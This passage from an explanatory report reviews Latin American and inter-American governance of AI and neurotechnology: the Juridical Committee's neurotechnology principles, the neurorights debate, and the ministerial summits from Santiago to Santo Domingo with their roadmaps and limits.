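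Principle 4 omits the draft's request for special attention to consent when someone plans to use the data to build models that predict behaviour. The request was one of the draft's most useful points about AI, because a person who agrees to a medical recording may not know what a later model could infer from it.

**Equal access.** Under Principle 5, states should make neurotechnology available fairly and use public policy to reduce existing inequalities. The Committee links access to the rights to health, life and personal integrity. It also wants protection against discrimination by the AI systems that neural interfaces use. If a company trained a communication device's decoder mostly on young adults, for example, the device might work badly for an older patient.

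**Limits on enhancement.** In Principle 6, the Committee asks states to regulate the use of neurotechnology to improve healthy people's abilities with particular caution and to set clear limits on it. The text doesn't call for a ban, although the heading refers to "exclusive" therapeutic use. The Committee explains that a total ban could drive the practice underground. It also worries about a social divide between people who enhance their abilities and those who cannot or choose not to.

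The remaining principles concern oversight and enforcement by states. Principle 2 calls for human rights to be protected from the design stage onwards, and in its notes the Committee recommends impact assessments throughout a device's life, with the participation of people it may affect. Principle 8 covers transparency, for which the notes recommend specialist audits. Under Principle 9, each state should set up an independent authority with technical expertise. Principle 10 calls for effective remedies, including access to a court and full reparation.

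The Committee thinks remedies should also reach across borders. It cites the Court's Advisory Opinion OC-23/17 (2017) on environmental damage, which held that people harmed abroad can come under a state's jurisdiction if an activity on its territory caused the harm. Brazil might therefore have to protect a Peruvian user of a headset from Brazil. It is unclear whether the Court would extend this reasoning from pollution to brain data, and the reasoning would not help the user if the headset came from the United States.

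### The dispute over neurorights

Neurorights are proposed human rights that would specifically protect the brain and mind. The best-known list, from Yuste and his colleagues, includes mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to enhancement and protection from bias.

Supporters argue that existing treaties leave gaps because their drafters did not foresee machines that could decode or alter mental activity. The Neurorights Foundation (2022), which Yuste co-founded, pointed out that the existing frameworks for neurotechnology, including the Committee's 2021 declaration, were all soft law and scattered among many institutions. Its proposals were more modest than the word "neurorights" suggests and included a common approach across the United Nations, further interpretation of current treaties, new soft law and a code of conduct.

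Critics answer that existing rights to privacy, freedom of thought, integrity and equality already cover most of the dangers. They also find the new rights vague. A right to free will, for instance, would require a way to distinguish wrongful influence from ordinary persuasion. A right against changes to brain activity faces a similar problem, because learning to read also changes the brain. The Committee's own notes list education among the ways to raise cognitive capacities.

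The Committee sides mostly with the critics. It listed the project on its agenda as work on "neurorights", but the ten principles do not use the word, and its notes describe them as an application of existing human-rights norms to neurotechnology. Orias (2022) likewise discusses the proposed principles in light of the rights in the American Convention. But the Committee also borrows from the supporters. The Convention protects "physical, mental, and moral integrity", and the Committee turns this into a more specific right against manipulation of one's "neurocognitive integrity". It avoids some of the vagueness by limiting the right to changes that endanger or affect personal integrity, which excludes ordinary changes such as those from learning to read.

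Chile offers some evidence about what a new provision adds. It amended its constitution in 2021 to require legislation that protects brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the US company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. The judges relied on both the amended guarantee of integrity and the older right to privacy. Both sides can cite the case, but it suggests that ordinary privacy law can provide much of the same protection if judges are willing to apply it.

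The Committee's approach is practical because national judges can already apply Article 11 to a neurotechnology headset, whereas a new right would need a treaty amendment or a judgment. However, judges in different countries may apply the article differently until the Court decides a case on neural data.

### Did later texts use the principles?

In June 2022 the Latin American and Caribbean Parliament (Parlatino), an assembly of national legislators, issued a declaration recommending legislation on neurotechnology. The Committee cited the declaration in 2023, which is the clearest link between the two bodies' work. It is unclear whether Parlatino's later model law on neurorights drew on the Committee's principles. The model law is also non-binding unless a country enacts it.

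UNESCO's member states adopted a global recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology on 5 November 2025, according to the press release that CSSP-JNU (2025) reprinted. The Committee had used a 2021 report by UNESCO's bioethics committee, so the two institutions were working from some of the same material. It is hard to tell how much the inter-American principles influenced the recommendation. According to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, the drafters drew on more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

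Other recent work has also started from existing law. Brian Nougrères (2025), the UN special rapporteur on the right to privacy, approached the subject through that right in *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies*. Ligthart and Istace (2025) wrote *Guiding Principles for States on Human Rights* to help states meet their existing human-rights obligations. The similarity does not prove that either work relied on the Committee, but it shows that the Committee's choice was not eccentric.

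### The project on AI and children

When the Committee adopted the neurotechnology principles, it also resolved to look further into immersive technology and AI. It was particularly concerned about children, people with disabilities, older people and prisoners. In August 2023 Orias proposed a new topic, the impact of AI-based technologies on human rights, with a special focus on children and adolescents. Nobody objected, and the Committee made him rapporteur.

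According to the OAS record of that session, Orias planned to compare the laws of different countries and consider developments such as the European Union's proposed AI legislation. He also planned to send OAS member states a questionnaire about their laws and experience, and use the results to prepare guidelines.

The topic stayed on the agendas that the Committee approved in December 2023 (Inter-American Juridical Committee, 2023) and March 2024 (Inter-American Juridical Committee, 2024). In August 2024 the Committee listed it again for the March 2025 session, with Alejandra Valencia Gartner as a second rapporteur (Inter-American Juridical Committee, 2024). The agendas show that the work was still under way in August 2024, but it is unclear whether the Committee has since adopted a declaration, report or guide on the subject.

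Guidelines could settle questions that the neurotechnology principles leave open, such as who should consent when a school wants to use AI on a pupil's data. Principle 4 calls for special protection for children but gives no ages or procedure. The 2022 draft had referred to "progressive autonomy", the idea that children should have more say in decisions as they mature. Applied to AI, this might mean that a parent decides for a six-year-old, but a sixteen-year-old must also agree. Consent may be the wrong safeguard for a system like Guanajuato's dropout scores, though, because families cannot easily refuse what a public school requires. In that case, guidelines would have to specify what schools may not do even with a parent's consent.

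The same three agendas include a separate project, under Martha Luna Véliz of Panama, on strengthening accountability in the use of information and communication technologies. Its title is broad enough to cover AI. Both projects could usefully address who is accountable for harm when a ministry buys a system, a company runs it and a teacher acts on its output.

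## The Santiago Declaration and the ministerial summits that followed

The Juridical Committee's members write as independent experts. Since 2023, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean have also been negotiating common positions on AI, with support from UNESCO and the regional development bank CAF. The resulting declarations are soft law, like the Committee's principles, but many of the people who approve them run the ministries that buy and regulate AI systems.

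### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO's General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence on 23 November 2021. González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025) summarise it in *Gobernanza global de la IA*, a survey of AI rules written for CELE, the freedom-of-expression centre in Buenos Aires. Under the recommendation, a human should take the final decision whenever the effects are hard to reverse or a life is at stake. Governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. People should be told when AI has contributed to a decision about them, and should be able to ask a public body to explain it.

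In 2023 UNESCO added two tools. Governments use the Readiness Assessment Methodology to measure how far they have applied the recommendation. The Ethical Impact Assessment is mainly for officials who are about to buy an AI system, so a ministry could use it before ordering software to rank welfare applicants.

González Mama and colleagues credit UNESCO with building on existing human-rights law instead of replacing it. They also note that UNESCO's recommendation works only if governments choose to apply it and companies cooperate. UNESCO therefore had a good reason to bring ministers together.

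CAF wanted Latin America and the Caribbean to gain influence by acting as a bloc on AI policy, while recognising that the countries had reached different levels of digital development, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023). The region had little say in global rules. González Mama and colleagues cite an estimate that Latin America has produced only 5 per cent of the norms on AI. They also report that a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI initiatives in 2024 and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of them.

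### What the ministers agreed in Santiago

The first summit took place in Santiago, Chile, on 23 and 24 October 2023. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that twenty countries took part, and Portus' *La Inteligencia Artificial (IA) en los puertos de América Latina* (2023) lists them: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Uruguay and Venezuela.

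Most of the principles in the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023) come from UNESCO. They include proportionality, safety, non-discrimination, gender equality, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. The ministers also affirmed that people have the same human rights online as offline.

Other passages are more specific to the region. The ministers wanted its people to take part in research and development, not just supply raw data or label it for little return. They took this point from a declaration researchers had signed in Montevideo that March. They also made it a priority to monitor AI's effects on workers, especially young people, and favoured sharing computing capacity between countries.

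The declaration is cautious about companies' obligations and new laws. The ministers called due diligence (checking for harm, preventing it and repairing it) an ethical minimum for everyone who develops or uses AI, but only in accordance with each country's own legislation, so a company in a country with no such legislation would owe very little. The governments also agreed to begin analysing whether they needed new legal frameworks, but this does not commit them to passing any.

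The ministers' most concrete decision was to set up a working group "with a view to" creating an intergovernmental council on AI for the region. Chile was to lead the group and call a meeting in the first half of 2024, and each country was to appoint a contact person. They also agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the group for two years. The ministers set no date for the council and did not describe its powers.

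This declaration is easy to confuse with a second Santiago Declaration, dated 8 November 2024, which came from a ministerial conference on the information society. The UN's Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) provides the conference's technical secretariat. In ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024), governments adopted eLAC2026, the latest version of a regional digital agenda that covers internet access, digital security, online trade and public services as well as AI.

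The two processes overlap. The digital agenda also had an AI working group, and ECLAC's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) names government bodies from Chile and Uruguay as the group's coordinators. Chile and Uruguay also led the ministerial working group, one after the other. This should have made it easier to share information, but it also meant that officials from two fairly small countries were running parallel discussions on much the same subject.

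### From Cartagena to Montevideo

Colombia hosted another meeting in Cartagena on 8 and 9 August 2024. Seventeen countries attended, including Guyana, Panama and Curaçao, which had not been at Santiago. *Cartagena de Indias Declaration for Governance, the construction of AI ecosystems* (2026), an entry in the AI policy catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), treats the meeting as part of the wider regional process but not as a formal UNESCO summit.

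In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la Gobernanza, la Construcción de Ecosistemas* (2024), the governments promised to exchange good practice on building general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese, on AI in public administration, and on training programmes. They also agreed to seek common positions in international forums, which was timely because the United Nations was about to adopt its Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital governance. The governments had to carry out most of these promises themselves, and verbs such as "promote" and "encourage" make it hard to tell whether they have kept them.

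The formal second summit took place in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024. In the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), the ministers made the working group a permanent forum, made the summit annual and transferred the group's leadership from Chile to Uruguay. UNESCO and CAF were to act as its technical secretariat. The ministers also stressed each country's power to set its own policies according to its interests and priorities.

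They approved a work plan, the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), with eleven products in five areas:

- **Governance and regulation:** a map of existing AI rules in the region, a method for designing and supervising new ones, and a subgroup on disinformation amplified by AI.
- **Skills and work:** a framework for teaching people to use AI safely, and workshops for government leaders.
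- **Vulnerable groups:** a guide to including gender in digital policy, and a study of racism and discrimination in AI for public security.
- **Environment:** a guide to using AI against disasters and environmental damage, and a study of the water, electricity and emissions that AI itself requires.
- **Infrastructure:** a study of demand for high-performance computing, and recommendations on governing the data that developers use to train algorithms.

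This was an improvement on Cartagena because somebody could check whether each item existed. Governments were to lead the work through the working group, with money and technical help from UNESCO and CAF. The governments gave themselves twelve months for everything except the data recommendations, which they expected to take longer. The working group was to review progress twice a year and report to the next summit.

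The study of public security could have been especially useful because governments that buy facial recognition or crime-prediction software often have little evidence about how it affects Indigenous people, Black people or poor neighbourhoods. A regional study would also have given the Commission facts to use in hearings on surveillance.

### Santo Domingo and the missing council

The participants in Montevideo unanimously chose the Dominican Republic to host the third summit, as Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024) reported. It took place more than twenty months later, on 25 and 26 June 2026, so the summit, though described as annual, had missed a year.

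According to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), the ministers made the working group a permanent coordinating body and the summits annual, both of which they had decided in Montevideo. They also approved a roadmap for 2026–2027 with the same five areas and another twelve-month horizon, which they described as a move from planning to implementation. UNESCO's *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026) likewise presents the agreement on concrete priorities as a further step in the process.

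Several of the new products continue work from the first roadmap:

| Subject | 2024–2025 | 2026–2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | A subgroup of national institutions, with special attention to elections | A regional group of specialists and a playbook for rapid responses |
| Gender | Exchanges of experience and a guide for policymakers | An open online course |
| Data | Recommendations on governing training data | A regional standard for data infrastructure |
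| Computing | A study of demand and of ways to share capacity | Studies and workshops on infrastructure and data sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out uses of data) |

It can be sensible to follow a guide with a course, or recommendations with a standard, but it is unclear how many of the eleven original products governments completed. The ministers credited the first roadmap with progress on "regional instruments", which could mean a finished method for drafting laws or a set of unfinished studies.

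The working group's stated goal in 2023 was to create an intergovernmental council, but the council does not appear to exist. The Montevideo declaration and roadmap do not mention it, and neither does the OECD's account of Santo Domingo. The permanent working group now handles coordination. Governments may have dropped the idea without explanation because they considered the working group enough, since a council would need agreed rules on membership, voting and money.

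The new disinformation group will bring together technical specialists, academics and international organisations to monitor disinformation and prepare a coordinated response, according to *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), a report by the science news service SciDev.Net. Gisselle Burbano, who heads UNESCO's AI ethics work for Latin America and the Caribbean, told SciDev.Net that frequent elections and heavy social media use leave the region increasingly exposed to disinformation.

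Luciana Benotti, who works on language models at the National University of Córdoba in Argentina, is less confident about a solution. She points out that no mathematical method can separate true from false information in the output of generative models. That is a good reason not to expect the group to produce an automatic truth detector, but much of its work does not require one. If a recording that clones a candidate's voice circulates two days before a vote, an electoral authority mainly needs to know whom to call, how to check the recording's origin and how to warn the public.

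Deciding what the group may recommend is harder. A playbook that advised governments to have posts removed before a court has reviewed them could conflict with the American Convention's ban on prior censorship. CELE's objection to the phrase "information integrity" also applies here. The group would therefore be wise to start with corrections, tracing and public warnings.

Federico Lecumberry, a machine-learning professor at Uruguay's University of the Republic, welcomed the group but noted that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the agreement. In Montevideo, the ministers had described their roadmap as a way to strengthen the region's "digital sovereignty". The omission may be a matter of drafting, but it is odd for a region that depends so heavily on foreign models and had complained in Santiago about supplying raw data to other people's industries.

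Thirty civil-society and academic organisations also contributed a position paper. The consultation included a survey, a webinar on 19 June and an in-person meeting on 24 June, the day before the ministers convened (Globethics, 2026). The organisations argued that AI governance can be legitimate and effective only if it is designed inclusively and based on human rights. With so little time before the summit, they had a better chance of influencing how governments carry out the roadmap than of changing its text.

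### The science ministers of the OAS

The OAS runs a separate process for its own members. Their science and technology ministers met in Washington on 12 and 13 December 2024, ten weeks after the Montevideo summit. In the OAS's *Towards the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Deployment of AI* (2024), they found "no coordinated hemispheric effort" to use AI responsibly for integral development, the OAS's term for combined economic and social progress.

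The ministers acknowledged the ethics summits in the same sentence as their finding, so the finding does not seem to be a judgment on the Santiago process. It is accurate if "hemispheric" means the whole of the Americas, because the summits do not include the United States or Canada.

The ministers committed to an inter-American agenda on AI and recommended model governance frameworks that each country could adapt. They created two working groups under the OAS science and technology committee, one on governance and regulation and the other on regional cooperation. Peru was elected to chair the committee until 2027, with Costa Rica and Honduras as vice-chairs, according to the OAS's *VII Meeting of Ministers and High Authorities of Science and Technology* (2024). It is unclear what the two groups have produced.

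The U.S. Mission to the OAS (2024) announced a grant of more than $1.1 million for a project to develop AI policy frameworks in the region. The announcement came less than six weeks before a change of administration in Washington, and it is uncertain whether the project received the full amount.

González Mama and colleagues examined the draft of the ministers' declaration and found little in it beyond calls to cooperate. The draft mentioned human rights but did not build them into the planned actions or specify which risks AI posed in the region. In the adopted text, the ministers likewise expressed concern about "the risks associated with the uses of AI technologies" without naming any.

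The declaration also cites an OAS security resolution that requested a study of AI in public security, including crime prevention and border control. That study was to treat these programmes as instrumental in fighting crime, whereas the Montevideo roadmap had included plans to study AI in public security as a possible source of racism. Governments could learn a lot from comparing the two studies, but neither declaration requires them to.

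Other parts of the OAS have also been working on AI. González Mama and colleagues describe an inter-American framework on data governance and AI, with guidelines in twelve areas, a study of the region and a model policy. The OAS opened the guidelines to public consultation in November 2024. In June 2026, the month of the Santo Domingo summit, the OAS General Secretariat set up an AI task force. The secretariat can advise governments and help them coordinate, but it cannot bind them.

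The parliament of MERCOSUR, the South American trade bloc, issued a recommendation on AI in 2026. This is also soft law, because the parliament cannot legislate for the bloc's members.

### Who takes part

Cuba does not participate in the OAS, but it attended the summits in Santiago, Cartagena and Montevideo. At Cartagena it entered a reservation about a paragraph thanking international organisations, including the OAS, because some of them did not represent every country in the region. Curaçao, an autonomous part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands, attended the Cartagena and Montevideo summits.

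Attendance has varied. The OECD's *Declaración de Santiago* names fifteen countries at Montevideo, although Diario Digital counted twenty. Ten countries appear on the lists for all three meetings: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Honduras, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. These ten are a reasonable core for a regional process, but Argentina and Mexico are each missing from at least one list.

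The absence of the United States and Canada lets Latin American and Caribbean governments agree on what they want before they negotiate with the United States, home to many of the largest AI companies. The drawback is that the US government has made no promises in this process about how those companies behave abroad. The OAS could in principle obtain such promises, but its science ministers' declaration contains none.

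### Do the declarations change anything?

Between August and December 2024, governments in the region approved four ministerial declarations that dealt with AI, in Cartagena, Montevideo, Santiago and Washington. Three of the declarations also included a call for less duplication.

Critics' more serious concern is that human rights come second. González Mama and colleagues found that most AI instruments worldwide follow a risk-based approach, in which duties depend on how dangerous a system seems, and that these instruments often mention rights but do little to protect them in practice. They cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of how this can go wrong, because it often lets a company decide for itself whether its system counts as high-risk. They expect the first binding laws to become models for other countries, which would give rights even less priority.

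The Santiago process only partly fits this description. The ministers started from human-rights law in 2023 and did not sort AI systems into levels of risk. The weakness is in their first roadmap, which consists of studies, guides, workshops and methods. A few concern discrimination or data protection, but none would give a person a way to challenge a decision. Someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty ranking would still have to rely on national law, or eventually on the Court's case law.

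National laws are also diverging. El Salvador, which took part in the Santiago and Montevideo summits, has passed a law to promote AI and created a national agency to encourage its development. Peru has issued regulations for its own AI promotion law, and the consultancy Niubox (2025) sees them as a first attempt to balance promotion and control. Niubox wants to limit regulatory risk for business, so its approval of a light approach is unsurprising, but the difference it describes is real. Other countries may go further in either direction, since almost none of the AI bills that CELE counted had become law.

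This shows how little the declarations restrict a country's AI policy, but it would be unfair to call it a breach of them, since the ministers in Montevideo expressly left each country free to choose its own. A government could promote AI with hardly any safeguards and still attend every summit in good standing.

Countries also struggle to carry out their own national plans. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Modelo de referencia para políticas de IA en el sector público* cites a regional index that described the situation in 2025 as "mucho plan y poca acción" (a lot of planning and little action). A ministry that lacks the staff to carry out its national plan will not be helped by more regional ones.

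The organisers can still make a good case for voluntary coordination. Burbano stresses how much the participating countries differ in infrastructure, law and institutional readiness. A binding text would have to suit both Brazil and Saint Lucia, and governments would probably spend years negotiating it. In the meantime, a small state can draft AI rules using a shared method that it could not afford to develop alone. Common positions may also give the region more weight in global talks.

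A treaty would not necessarily protect people better either. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, opened the first international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Argentina, Mexico and Peru took part in the negotiations, but no Latin American country had signed by February 2025. González Mama and colleagues note that the treaty exempts national security and lets governments choose how far its obligations apply to private companies. These are two of the areas where people in Latin America most need protection.

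A voluntary process is probably the right choice for shared research, training and technical standards. It is much weaker for controlling police surveillance or automated welfare decisions, because the governments that most need limits can ignore them. Burbano told SciDev.Net that UNESCO's most important indicator is how many countries turn their commitments into concrete policies, rather than how many documents they produce. The working group could publish that number before each summit, along with the name of every government that has used one of the group's products to write or change a rule.
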